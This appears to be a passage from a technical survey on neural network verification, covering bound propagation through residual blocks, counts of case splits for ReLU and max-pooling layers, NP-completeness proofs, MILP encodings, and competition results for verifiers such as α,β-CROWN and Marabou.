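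which lies between −1 and 0.5. The shared symbol e₁ has partly cancelled. The upper limit remains loose because the zonotope allows h to be smaller than x.

### Adding up coefficients on the way back

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can work backward from the output, replacing each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of earlier values until the bounds depend only on the network's inputs. At a residual block, they propagate the coefficients back through both the skip connection and the block's layers, then add the results at the block's input x.

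For the upper bound in the example, the calculation starts from y = x − h. The shortcut returns the coefficient 1 to x, and the branch passes −1 to h. A negative coefficient calls for a lower bound on h, and any line h ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The branch therefore returns −α to x. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α.

With α = 1, the coefficients cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact, but with α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. The bound therefore depends as much on the choice of line as on the addition. α,β-CROWN tunes such lines by gradient ascent, and its library supports residual connections and general computation graphs, as its developers explain in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

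For the lower bound, h ≤ (x + 1)/2 implies that the branch contributes at least −x/2 − 1/2. Adding x from the shortcut gives y ≥ x/2 − 1/2, which is at least −1. A verifier that minimized the shortcut and the branch separately would add −1 to −1 and get a lower bound of −2.

The table compares the ranges that these methods give for y.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −1 | 0 |
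| Interval arithmetic | −2 | 1 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 0.5 |
| Backward propagation with h ≥ 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Backward propagation with h ≥ x | −1 | 0 |
| Linear program with the triangle | −1 | 0 |

The backward calculation must also replace a value with its bounds only after every layer that uses the value has returned a coefficient. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and r = ReLU(x) feeds both routes of a block that computes y = r − r. The total coefficient of r is 0, so y = 0 and the verifier doesn't need to relax the ReLU. If it handled the two coefficients separately, it would use the upper line (x + 1)/2 for one r and a lower line αx for the other. Its best upper bound would then be 0.5, with α = 1/2.

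### Tools that accept only a chain

Some verifiers cannot read networks with parallel computation paths, so the designer of one competition benchmark made up of such networks stacks the paths into a single fully connected chain whose weight matrices are mostly zeros. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier nnenum gained some support for residual connections only in 2026.

A translator can turn a residual block into a chain by carrying x through the branch's layers. The obstacle is the ReLU, which would replace negative values of x with zero. Two formulas, both used earlier to build max-pooling from ReLUs, get around it:

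x = ReLU(x − l) + l and x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The ReLU in the first formula is stable if l is a proven lower bound on x, while both ReLUs in the second may need a case split.

In the example l is −1. The first affine layer outputs x and x + 1, the ReLU layer turns them into h = ReLU(x) and c = ReLU(x + 1), and the second affine layer computes

y = c − 1 − h.

The verifier recognizes that c is stable and writes c = x + 1, which restores y = x − h with a single unstable unit. The second formula gives

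y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − h.

If the tool detects that ReLU(x) and h are the same function of the same input, it cancels them, leaving y = −ReLU(−x), which again ranges from −1 to 0. Otherwise, the query has three unstable units, each with its own triangle. At x = 0, the relaxation then allows ReLU(x) = 0.5 while ReLU(−x) and h are 0, so the upper bound on y rises to 0.5. A property such as y ≤ 0.25, which needed no split before, now needs at least one.

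In many ResNets, x is the output of a ReLU, so it is never negative. Then l = 0 is valid, and the unit that carries x computes ReLU(x) = x.

For a convolutional block, the translator gives the first convolution one extra output channel per input channel. A 3 by 3 kernel with 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere copies a channel unchanged, even at a padded border, because the padded zeros are multiplied by zero weights. An ordinary convolution has one constant per channel, so l must be a lower bound for the whole channel. The second convolution then adds the copied channel and l to its usual output. A block with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values gains 65,536 ReLUs, all of them stable, which enlarge the file without adding possible splits. A branch with two ReLU layers needs a copy at each layer.

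If a translator computes l for a small region around one photograph, it must check that l still holds before reusing the file for another photograph. Computing l over the full range of pixel values avoids this check, and the ReLU remains stable even though l is looser.

### Recovering the structure from constraints

The reverse problem arises when a query contains only constraints and no network file. Wu and colleagues report this with Decima, which uses a neural network to schedule jobs on a shared computing cluster. The network processes a graph of jobs and is difficult to express directly in ONNX, so the verification team entered it as linear and nonlinear constraints through Marabou's Python interface.

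An exact search can use that list directly, but the bound methods above also need a record of which values feed into which. Marabou infers a feed-forward structure with residual connections from the constraints and uses it to compute bounds. It stores the network as a graph in which each layer records its source layers, so a layer can have more than one source. If the inference fails, Marabou does not start the component that computes these bounds.

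The property was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this property for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations for some.

### Results on residual networks

Tjeng and colleagues showed early on that exact verification can handle a large residual network. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, two fully connected layers and 107,496 ReLUs. With each colour value allowed to change by up to 8/255, verification took an average of 15.23 seconds per image and reached the 1,200-second time limit on 0.31 per cent of images. An average of 1,906 ReLUs per image, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, were possibly unstable.

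The classifier was poor, mislabelling 72.93 per cent of the unmodified test images, compared with the 90 per cent expected from random guessing. The verifier bounded the error under attack between 77.29 and 77.60 per cent, so fewer than a quarter of the images were both correctly labelled and robust. The network had been trained for provable robustness, and the result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to verify an accurate residual classifier.

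The current competition uses larger tasks. Its CIFAR-100 benchmark has 100 classes and two residual networks, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers. Its TinyImageNet benchmark has 200 classes and one network with 17 convolutional layers. All three networks have eight residual blocks, two fully connected layers and, according to Ladner and colleagues, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Each benchmark has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds. The table gives the 2026 results for six of the tools.

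| Tool | CIFAR-100: proofs | CIFAR-100: counterexamples | CIFAR-100: solved | TinyImageNet: proofs | TinyImageNet: counterexamples | TinyImageNet: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 79.0% | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 68.5% | 100 | 36 | 68.0% |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 61.0% | 104 | 36 | 70.0% |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 59.5% | 75 | 35 | 55.0% |
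| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% | 0 | 35 | 17.5% |

Vibecheck is a new tool built in two months with the AI system Claude Code. SuperSimple is a minimal baseline that runs an attack and then backward bound propagation, with tuned lines but no splitting. It found about as many counterexamples as the leading tools but no proofs. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify, so the percentages describe only the harder cases. The networks were trained with the same kind of bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary classifiers.

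Some recent progress comes from better use of the search tree. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) turns finished subproblems into new constraints, much as Planet stores rules against conflicting phases. After finishing the subproblem in which units 1 and 3 are both in the zero phase, the verifier adds a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 for their binary variables. This constraint alone rarely helps, because the other branches of the same tree already differ in at least one of these phases. A constraint with fewer phases excludes more of the remaining search, so the method drops the phases that contributed least and checks whether the rest still suffice for a proof.

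On the 2024 versions of the two benchmarks, the method raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125 for CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 for TinyImageNet. At most 168 and 157 instances could have been provable. Constraints generated by an MILP solver brought no gain on these networks, because the solver does not scale to their size. Marabou, which can represent residual connections, proved none of these instances in the 2024 competition. (Zhou and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters for the networks in these benchmarks, which conflicts with the competition's figures.)

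The 2026 winner's 127 and 139 proofs are close to those 2024 numbers. The comparison is rough because the images and hardware may differ, but it doesn't suggest a large advance on these two benchmarks.

Residual connections alone do not prevent verification tools from solving an instance. In a 2026 competition, three tools solved all 12 instances of a control benchmark whose residual networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. On six convolutional image classifiers from the same competition, the best tool solved 63.3 per cent of 60 instances. This lower figure is not evidence that shortcuts make verification easier, because the designer of the image benchmark chose most of its instances from those that took α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or exceeded its 1,000-second limit.

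## How many extra case splits does each layer add?

A case split fixes the phase of a unit, so a layer can add splits only if its units have more than one phase. The table lists the number of phases each unit has before a verifier applies any bounds.

| Layer or unit | Phases per unit |
|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling, batch normalization, residual addition | 1 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value | 2 |
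| Clipping, such as ReLU6 | 3 |
| Maximum of k inputs | k |

Once every unit has a fixed phase, all the constraints are linear and one linear program decides the query. In the worst case, a solver needs one such program for every combination of phases. The number of combinations is the product of all the units' phase counts, which is at most Kᵁ for U unstable units with at most K phases each. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this bound. Twenty unstable ReLUs have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion. Each ReLU that the verifier proves stable halves the number.

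### A layer of ReLUs with max-pooling

Take a layer with 8 channels of 28 by 28 ReLUs that feeds max-pooling over separate 2 by 2 windows. It has 8 × 28 × 28 = 6,272 ReLUs with two phases each, and 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 windows with four phases each. The nominal number of combinations is

2⁶²⁷² × 4¹⁵⁶⁸ = 2⁹⁴⁰⁸,

which has more than 2,800 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible or redundant, as a single window shows. Its four ReLUs and one maximum have 2⁴ × 4 = 64 combinations:

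- In 28 of them, the maximum selects an input whose ReLU is in the zero phase while another ReLU passes its input through. The output is then 0, so every passing input must be exactly 0 too. These combinations cover only borderline inputs that other combinations already include.
- In 4 of them, all four ReLUs are in the zero phase. The output is 0 whichever input the maximum selects.
- In the remaining 32, the selected ReLU passes its input through. The output equals that input, and the phases of the other three ReLUs make no difference to it.

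The window's output therefore has only five possible formulas: 0, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Merging the ReLUs into the maximum, as max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), gives one five-way choice per window and 5¹⁵⁶⁸ (about 2³⁶⁴¹) combinations for the layer.

A translator can also take the maximum first and then apply one ReLU to the result. This gives the same output because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Reordering, like merging, requires that no other layer uses the separate ReLU outputs. The table compares four exact descriptions of the layer.

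| Description of each window | Combinations per window | Combinations for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four ReLUs, then a tree of three more | 128 | 2¹⁰⁹⁷⁶ |
| Four ReLUs, then a four-way choice | 64 | 2⁹⁴⁰⁸ |
| Four-way choice, then one ReLU | 8 | 2⁴⁷⁰⁴ |
| One five-way choice | 5 | about 2³⁶⁴¹ |

All four versions describe the same function, so the nominal count depends heavily on how the translator writes the layer. The count can also be misleading when comparing layers. Average pooling adds no phases of its own, but every ReLU in the window still affects the mean, so the same layer with average pooling has 2⁶²⁷² combinations, far more than the merged version of max-pooling.

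### Four cases or eight

A maximum of four inputs has four phases, while the equivalent tree has three ReLUs and therefore eight combinations. The tree computes

p = max(x₁, x₂), q = max(x₃, x₄), y = max(p, q),

with one ReLU for each comparison. All eight combinations can occur, since the winner of one pair doesn't determine the winner of the other. A solver can nevertheless finish with four cases if it splits on the last comparison first.

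In the branch p ≥ q, the output is y = p. A second split, on x₁ and x₂, leaves y = x₁ or y = x₂. The order of x₃ and x₄ is still undecided, but it does not affect the output. Even with the ReLU for x₃ and x₄ relaxed, the query contains q ≥ x₃ and q ≥ x₄, which together with p ≥ q ensure that neither input exceeds y. If the linear program returns a value of q that is too large, lowering it to the larger of x₃ and x₄ breaks no other constraint. The branch p ≤ q works the same way, so the search ends with four cases after three splits.

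This works only if q has no other use in the network and the solver accepts a result without fixing every phase. The solver can check a proposed counterexample by running the real network on the counterexample's pixel values.

The number of cases also depends on the order of the splits. A solver that splits on both pairs before the last comparison gets all eight cases. If it splits on x₁ and x₂ first, then on the last comparison, and then on x₃ and x₄ only where q is larger, it gets six. For k inputs, working backward from the last comparison gives k cases out of 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations. That is 9 out of 256 for a 3 by 3 window and 16 out of 32,768 for a 4 by 4 window.

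### Impossible combinations

The phases of units that share inputs depend on each other. Ten ReLUs that each receive a weighted sum of the same two inputs have 1,024 nominal phase combinations. But each ReLU changes phase along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. At least 968 combinations therefore contain no input, except perhaps on a border.

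With n ReLUs and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + …,

where the last term is the number of ways to choose d of the n ReLUs. If the 6,272 ReLUs in the example read a digit image of 784 pixels directly, this formula limits them to about 2³⁴⁰⁰ combinations instead of 2⁶²⁷². A small region around one photograph usually meets far fewer, because most of the borders do not pass through it.

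Computing bounds rules out many of these impossible phases before the search starts, but not all of them. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU is stable is NP-hard, so verifiers use bounds that are quick to compute. As a result, a published count of unstable units usually includes some that are stable.

### Pruning and the order of splits

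Even 100 unstable ReLUs have about 10³⁰ phase combinations, so a solver must rule out most of them in large groups. If a relaxation proves the property after the solver has fixed three of the 100 phases, the proof rules out 2⁹⁷ combinations. Ostrovsky and colleagues describe case splitting as often the most computationally demanding part of verification. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), solvers therefore commonly keep splits rare and first try to fix phases by tightening bounds.

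How soon a branch closes depends on which unit the solver splits. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives an example with two ReLUs. Splitting on the first produces a branch that immediately contradicts the query. Splitting on the second only establishes which of two inputs is larger, so the first ReLU stays undecided in both branches and the solver has to continue.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use false counterexamples to choose the next split. When a relaxation fails to prove the property, it yields an input at which its lower bound is smallest. If the real network behaves correctly at that input, the counterexample is false and the error comes from the relaxed units. The method measures the gap between the top edge of each unit's triangle and the true ReLU output at that input, then weights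 it by the unit's influence on the bound.

The unit with the widest input range does not always have the largest gap. In one example, a unit has an input range of −2 to 18 and receives 8 at the false counterexample. The triangle allows an output of 9, so the gap is 1. Another unit has a range of −4 to 4 and receives 0, where its triangle allows an output of 2, so the gap is 2. If both units have the same influence, the solver should split the one with the narrower range.

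Li and colleagues built this rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, which estimates the benefit of each split from existing bounds, and FSB, which tries out candidate splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches explored per image, with the median in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | New rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
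| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

The medians are far below the means, so a few difficult images account for almost all the branches. The rules differ most on those images. On the Wide network, the new rule has a lower median than BaBSR but a much higher mean. FSB explored the fewest branches throughout, but it spends time trying out splits. On the Deep network it averaged 10.27 seconds per image, against 7.07 for the new rule.

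### How affine layers change the count

Affine layers have no phases to split, but they determine the ranges that reach the next ReLUs. A wide range is more likely to include both signs, which makes the unit unstable. With interval arithmetic, the effect of each layer on the width u − l is easy to calculate:

- A convolution multiplies the width of each input by the size of its weight and adds the results.
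- A residual addition adds the widths of its two inputs.
- Average pooling takes the mean of the widths in its window.
- Max-pooling, which is not affine, never produces a range wider than the widest one in its window.

Ranges can grow very fast in a network with random weights. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated that with Xavier initialization, a standard way to set the starting weights, a layer multiplies the average width of the ranges by √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. For a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, that is a factor of about 45. Almost all ReLUs were unstable at the start of training, and training for provable robustness gradually made most of them stable.

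Batch normalization can change whether a unit is stable. For pixels between 0 and 1, the kernel (1, −1) produces values between −1 and 1, so a ReLU after it is unstable. If a normalization computes y = 2v + 2 in between, the range becomes 0 to 4 and the ReLU is stable. A shift can also make a stable ReLU unstable. For example, subtracting 2 from a range of 1 to 3 gives −1 to 1. Scaling alone cannot change stability, because multiplying a range by a nonzero number does not change whether it contains both positive and negative values.

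There is little experimental evidence on which effect dominates. Shi, Wang and colleagues studied batch normalization in networks trained with interval bounds. This training tends to push ReLUs permanently into the zero phase, because their output ranges are tightest there. Adding batch normalization after every convolution and fully connected layer reduced the imbalance between ReLUs that are always zero and ReLUs that always pass their input through. Both kinds are stable, so shifting units from one to the other does not reduce the number of splits.

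In the same experiments, adding batch normalization after every layer of a seven-layer convolutional network improved provable robustness on CIFAR-10. The share of images without a robustness proof fell from 69.43 to 67.01 per cent, though with a shorter training schedule the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The proofs used interval bounds alone, so these figures do not measure how many splits an exact solver would need.

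There seems to be no published comparison of unstable units for pooling. Pooling over separate 2 by 2 windows reduces the number of values by a factor of four. If the next convolution keeps the height, width and number of channels unchanged, it has a quarter as many ReLUs as it would without pooling. The number of unstable ReLUs still depends on the weights and the input region.

### Do unstable units predict solving time?

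The clearest evidence that more unstable units slow verification comes from two digit classifiers, each with 4,804 ReLUs, that Tjeng and colleagues compared. The network trained on adversarial examples had about 4.5 times as many possibly unstable units as the one trained for provable robustness, and took about 39 times as long to verify. The true difference in time is larger, because the solver reached its time limit on 3 per cent of the adversarially trained network's images without deciding them.

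The second network needed nearly 400 times as many subproblems on average, while its nominal number of phase combinations was about 2⁴²⁵ times as high. Fewer unstable units thus went with a much shorter search, but the difference was far smaller than the worst-case formula would give. For both networks, the solver needed no subproblems on at least half of the images. The second network's average comes from a minority of hard cases: 5 per cent of its images needed at least 3,529 subproblems, and one needed 50,360.

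The comparison does not isolate the effect of unstable units, because bounds ruled out an average of 6.57 wrong labels per image for the first network and 3.14 for the second. The second network's queries therefore had more possible counterexamples to exclude. The next table adds other networks from the same experiments. The first five classify digits with ε = 0.1, and the residual network classifies CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255.

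| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean subproblems | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 1.91 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional, provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8.18 | 46.33 |
| Fully connected, adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.69 |
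| Fully connected, provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,641 | 312.43 |
| Residual, provable robustness | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 41 | 15.23 |

Across architectures, the number of unstable units poorly predicts how much work the solver must do. The residual network had the most unstable units but took only 15 seconds, possibly because its accuracy is low and an image it already mislabels is itself a counterexample. The 500-unit network had slightly fewer unstable units than the large convolutional one but needed more than 500 times as many subproblems. The solver could not rule out any wrong labels in advance for the 500-unit network.

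Solving time is an imperfect measure of splitting because it includes the time spent computing bounds, which took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds for the first network in the table. Computing bounds is worthwhile when it makes the remaining search trivial, but it means a network can take longer to verify without needing more splits.

The number of unstable units can change abruptly with the size of the input region. The first network was trained for ε = 0.1, and when Tjeng and colleagues raised ε above 0.102, the number of possibly unstable units jumped. Two networks trained in other ways showed no such jump. A count measured at one value of ε may therefore be a poor estimate of the count at a nearby value.

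*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports a more controlled test, comparing digit classifiers trained identically except for a penalty on unstable ReLUs. With a strong penalty, the network had 16 per cent as many unstable units and verification was 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties reduced accuracy by less than half a point and still made verification 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10 the speedup was smaller, between 1.6 and 3.7 times.

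*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports a similar pattern for networks trained to keep each ReLU in the same phase for nearby inputs. Combining this objective with existing training methods increased the share of stable units in every test, and in most cases the verifier proved more properties in less time. The combined methods lost some accuracy. In both studies, the training changed the weights as well as the number of unstable units, so tighter bounds elsewhere in the network may explain part of the speedup.

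Weights can affect the search even when the number of ReLUs is fixed. For the 500-unit network, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80 per cent of first-layer weights and 25 per cent of second-layer weights, then rescaled the rest. Mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent. They suggest the sparser network gave the solver a smaller problem with fewer numerical difficulties.

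### What the worst case means

Exponential growth on some networks is probably unavoidable. Katz and colleagues claimed in the Reluplex paper that deciding ReLU queries is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a solution is quick to check. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

The original proof that solutions are quick to check relied on guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but it didn't establish that a counterexample with a manageable number of digits must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of every unit, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Their argument covers every piecewise-linear function of one input and also limits the number of digits a counterexample needs.

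The other half shows that a fast method for ReLU queries would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Sälzer and Lange turn any such puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with two ReLUs that compute

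ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½).

This sum is the distance of x from ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1, which stand for false and true. Each clause gets one further ReLU. For "A or B or not C", with inputs a, b and c, it is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b).

If all inputs are 0 or 1, the clause term equals 1 when the clause is false (a = b = 0 and c = 1) and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the variable terms and subtracts the clause terms. With n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The output can therefore equal n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

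Max-pooling queries are also NP-complete. Networks with both ReLUs and max-pooling are at least as hard to verify in the worst case as networks with only ReLUs, because the ReLU networks in the proof are a special case. Removing the ReLUs does not help if a maximum may include a constant, since max(x, 0) is a ReLU. Solutions remain quick to check because, once the largest input in every window is specified, only one linear program has to be solved. NP-completeness doesn't determine which layer takes longer to verify in a given network.

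Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise-linear units has a fixed limit, however large the affine layers are. An earlier version of their paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLUs as the source of the hardness. For a particular query, stable units do not count toward this number, so a solver needs at most 1,024 linear programs if there are at most ten unstable ReLUs.

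NP-completeness is a worst-case result. It implies that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which remains an open question. It doesn't show how hard any one network is to verify, or imply that a solver must visit every combination of phases. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles over the whole range of inputs, while a robustness query usually covers a small region around one image. On every network Li and colleagues tested, α,β-CROWN explored at most 52 branches for at least half of the images, though it ran out of time on up to 5 per cent of them.

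## Why do equivalent encodings differ in solving time?

Two encodings with the same solutions can take very different times to solve because the search uses relaxations, and a tighter relaxation closes more subproblems without a split. Li and colleagues call the area between a unit's linear bounds and its true output the relaxation error. Fixing the unit's phase removes that error but requires a split.

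One competition benchmark exploits this deliberately. ReluSplitter, which Ladner and colleagues describe, takes a network and a property and generates an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. It does so by making stable units unstable. For example, a ReLU whose input x lies between 1 and 3 simply passes x through, but

x = 2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x)

computes the same value with two unstable units. The generated instances have three times the time limit of the originals.

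### Relaxing a maximum

Take y = max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The encoding with one binary variable per input has the upper limits

y ≤ x₁ + (1 − a₁), y ≤ x₂ + (1 − a₂), a₁ + a₂ = 1.

If the binary variables may take fractional values, adding the two limits gives 2y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

Rewriting y as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives the same upper bound. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

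Planet instead limits y to the largest lower bound plus the amount by which each input exceeds its own lower bound, which here gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, this limit equals the true maximum of 0, while the other two relaxations allow y = 1/2. Together with y ≤ 1, Planet's limit is the tightest possible linear description over this box.

The differences grow with the window size. For four inputs between 0 and 1, the table lists the largest y that each relaxation allows when all inputs are 0.

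| Encoding | Largest y allowed |
|---|---|
| One binary variable per input | 0.75 |
| Inputs numbered in binary | 1 |
| Tree of ReLUs | 1 |
| Planet's limit | 0 |

Numbering the inputs in binary uses two fewer binary variables but gives a looser relaxation. When both variables equal 1/2, every upper limit rises by 1, so the relaxation allows any output up to 1.

A gap of 1/2 per unit can greatly increase the number of branches a solver has to search. Suppose a network has ten separate windows of two inputs each, adds up y − x₁ − x₂ over all of them, and should never output 0.25 or more. The property holds because the maximum of two nonnegative numbers never exceeds their sum. With Planet's limit, the first linear program proves it. With one binary variable per input, any window the solver has not yet split can contribute 1/2 on its own, so every branch has to split all ten. A search that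 adds no constraints of its own therefore ends with 1,024 branches.

### Sharp and ideal formulations

The convex hull of a unit's true input-output pairs is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, and no linear description can be tighter. Anderson and colleagues call an MILP formulation sharp if its relaxation allows exactly the inputs and outputs in this hull. A sharp formulation is ideal if the binary variables are also whole numbers at every corner of the relaxed region. Linear programming solvers usually return corners, so an ideal formulation of a single unit would need no splits. This guarantee no longer holds once many units share a network, but the relaxation is still tighter.

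The big-M encoding of a ReLU is ideal if the solver knows only that its input lies between l and u. It stops being even sharp when the input is a weighted sum of other variables. Anderson and colleagues show this with

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5),

where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The sum ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the big-M upper limits are y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the unit outputs 0, but with a = 0.5 both limits allow y = 0.25. The encoding sees only the value of the sum, −0.5, which other inputs could also produce. It ignores that this particular point is a corner of the box.

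Treating the weighted sum and the ReLU together adds two more limits:

y ≤ x₁ − 0.5a and y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a.

At x₂ = 0, the second constraint and y ≥ 0 together force a = 0 and y = 0. The error it removes can be large. For example, if a ReLU adds ten inputs between −1 and 1, and the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows an output of 5.

The general rule builds each upper limit from one term per input. If mᵢ and Mᵢ are the smallest and largest values of wᵢxᵢ, input i contributes either wᵢxᵢ − mᵢ(1 − a) or Mᵢa, and the constant b contributes ba. A unit with n inputs therefore has 2ⁿ upper limits, and including all of them makes the formulation ideal. A convolution with a 4 by 4 kernel over 16 channels has 256 inputs per unit, which makes it impossible to write out every limit. The solver instead starts with the big-M limits and adds others only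 when a relaxed solution violates them. It can find the most violated limit quickly by picking the smaller of the two terms for each input separately.

### The same idea for max-pooling

Anderson and colleagues give a sharp formulation for the maximum of k affine functions over a box. Each upper limit on the maximum uses one of k terms for each input, so n inputs give kⁿ limits, which the solver again adds as needed. For k = 2 the formulation is also ideal.

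Applied to max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, it yields four limits:

y ≤ x₁ + a₂, y ≤ x₂ + a₁, y ≤ x₁ + x₂, y ≤ 1.

The first two are the big-M limits, and the last two are Planet's description. So a translator can make this unit's MILP ideal by adding two inequalities.

Even without the extra limits, knowing the preceding affine map gives smaller constants. Suppose the two values in a window are v + w and v − w, with v between 0 and 10 and w between −1 and 1. Both range from −1 to 11, so the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues uses the constant 11 − (−1) = 12, and its relaxation allows y up to v + 6. But the values never differ by more than 2, and using 2 as the constant lowers the limit to v + 1, which is the best possible. Neighbouring outputs of a convolution often share pixels, so their difference can vary much less than either value.

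Anderson and colleagues compute such constants for each ordered pair of functions, 12 pairs for a 2 by 2 window and 72 for a 3 by 3 window. Finding the tightest constants requires solving a linear program for each pair. Slightly looser ones come directly from the corners of the box, as in this example. If a ReLU comes before the pooling, the translator has to merge it into the maximum first.

### What tightness costs

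Another ideal formulation of a ReLU gives each phase its own copy of the inputs, but this makes the encoding much larger. For a fully connected layer with 800 inputs and 100 units, it needs 80,100 continuous variables, while the big-M encoding needs 100.

Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on two digit classifiers with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They used Gurobi to run 100 queries on each network, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 1,800 seconds. Times in the table are geometric means.

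| Encoding | Normal training: seconds | Fastest on | Sparse weights: seconds | Fastest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M plus the new limits | 174 | 81 | 14 | 100 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own added constraints | 1,233 | 0 | 994 | 0 |
| Big-M with no added constraints | 1,800 | 0 | 1,731 | 0 |
| Copied inputs | 890 | 6 | 1,253 | 0 |

All four encodings describe the same network, yet the fastest was about seven times as fast as ordinary big-M on the first classifier and about seventy times as fast on the second. The copied-input encoding is as tight as possible for each unit, but it was slower than ordinary big-M on the sparse network. A tighter relaxation saves time only if it closes enough subproblems to make up for the extra work on each linear program. These networks contain ReLUs and no max-pooling, so the experiments don't measure how much the sharp formulation of a maximum would help.

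The same trade-off arises when a relaxation covers several units at once. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes these joint bounds for only a small selection of units, because computing them for every unit takes too much computation.

### Loose constants

The quality of the constants affects solving time as much as the form of the encoding does. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs trained for provable robustness, again with ε = 0.1, by removing one optimization at a time from their verifier.

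| Change | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Total (s) | Mean subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds computed over all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| One symmetric constant per ReLU | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

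The last change replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. For l = −1 and u = 3, this gives M = 3. At x = −1, the real unit outputs 0 and the original relaxation allows only y = 0, but the looser relaxation with M also allows y = 1.

Mean total time rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds, and 97 per cent of the new total was spent computing bounds. A likely reason is that the linear programs for later layers contain the constraints of earlier ones, so looser constants in early layers leave more units that need bounds that are slow to compute. The search also involved about 670 times as many subproblems.

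In the second row, which serves as a control, the verifier obtains its bounds differently but the encoding is no weaker, and the mean number of subproblems stays the same. The third row uses bounds that are valid for every image, so they can be computed once and reused. That computation took 3,593 seconds, which the table excludes. These bounds are looser for any particular image, which made the search about 700 times as long.

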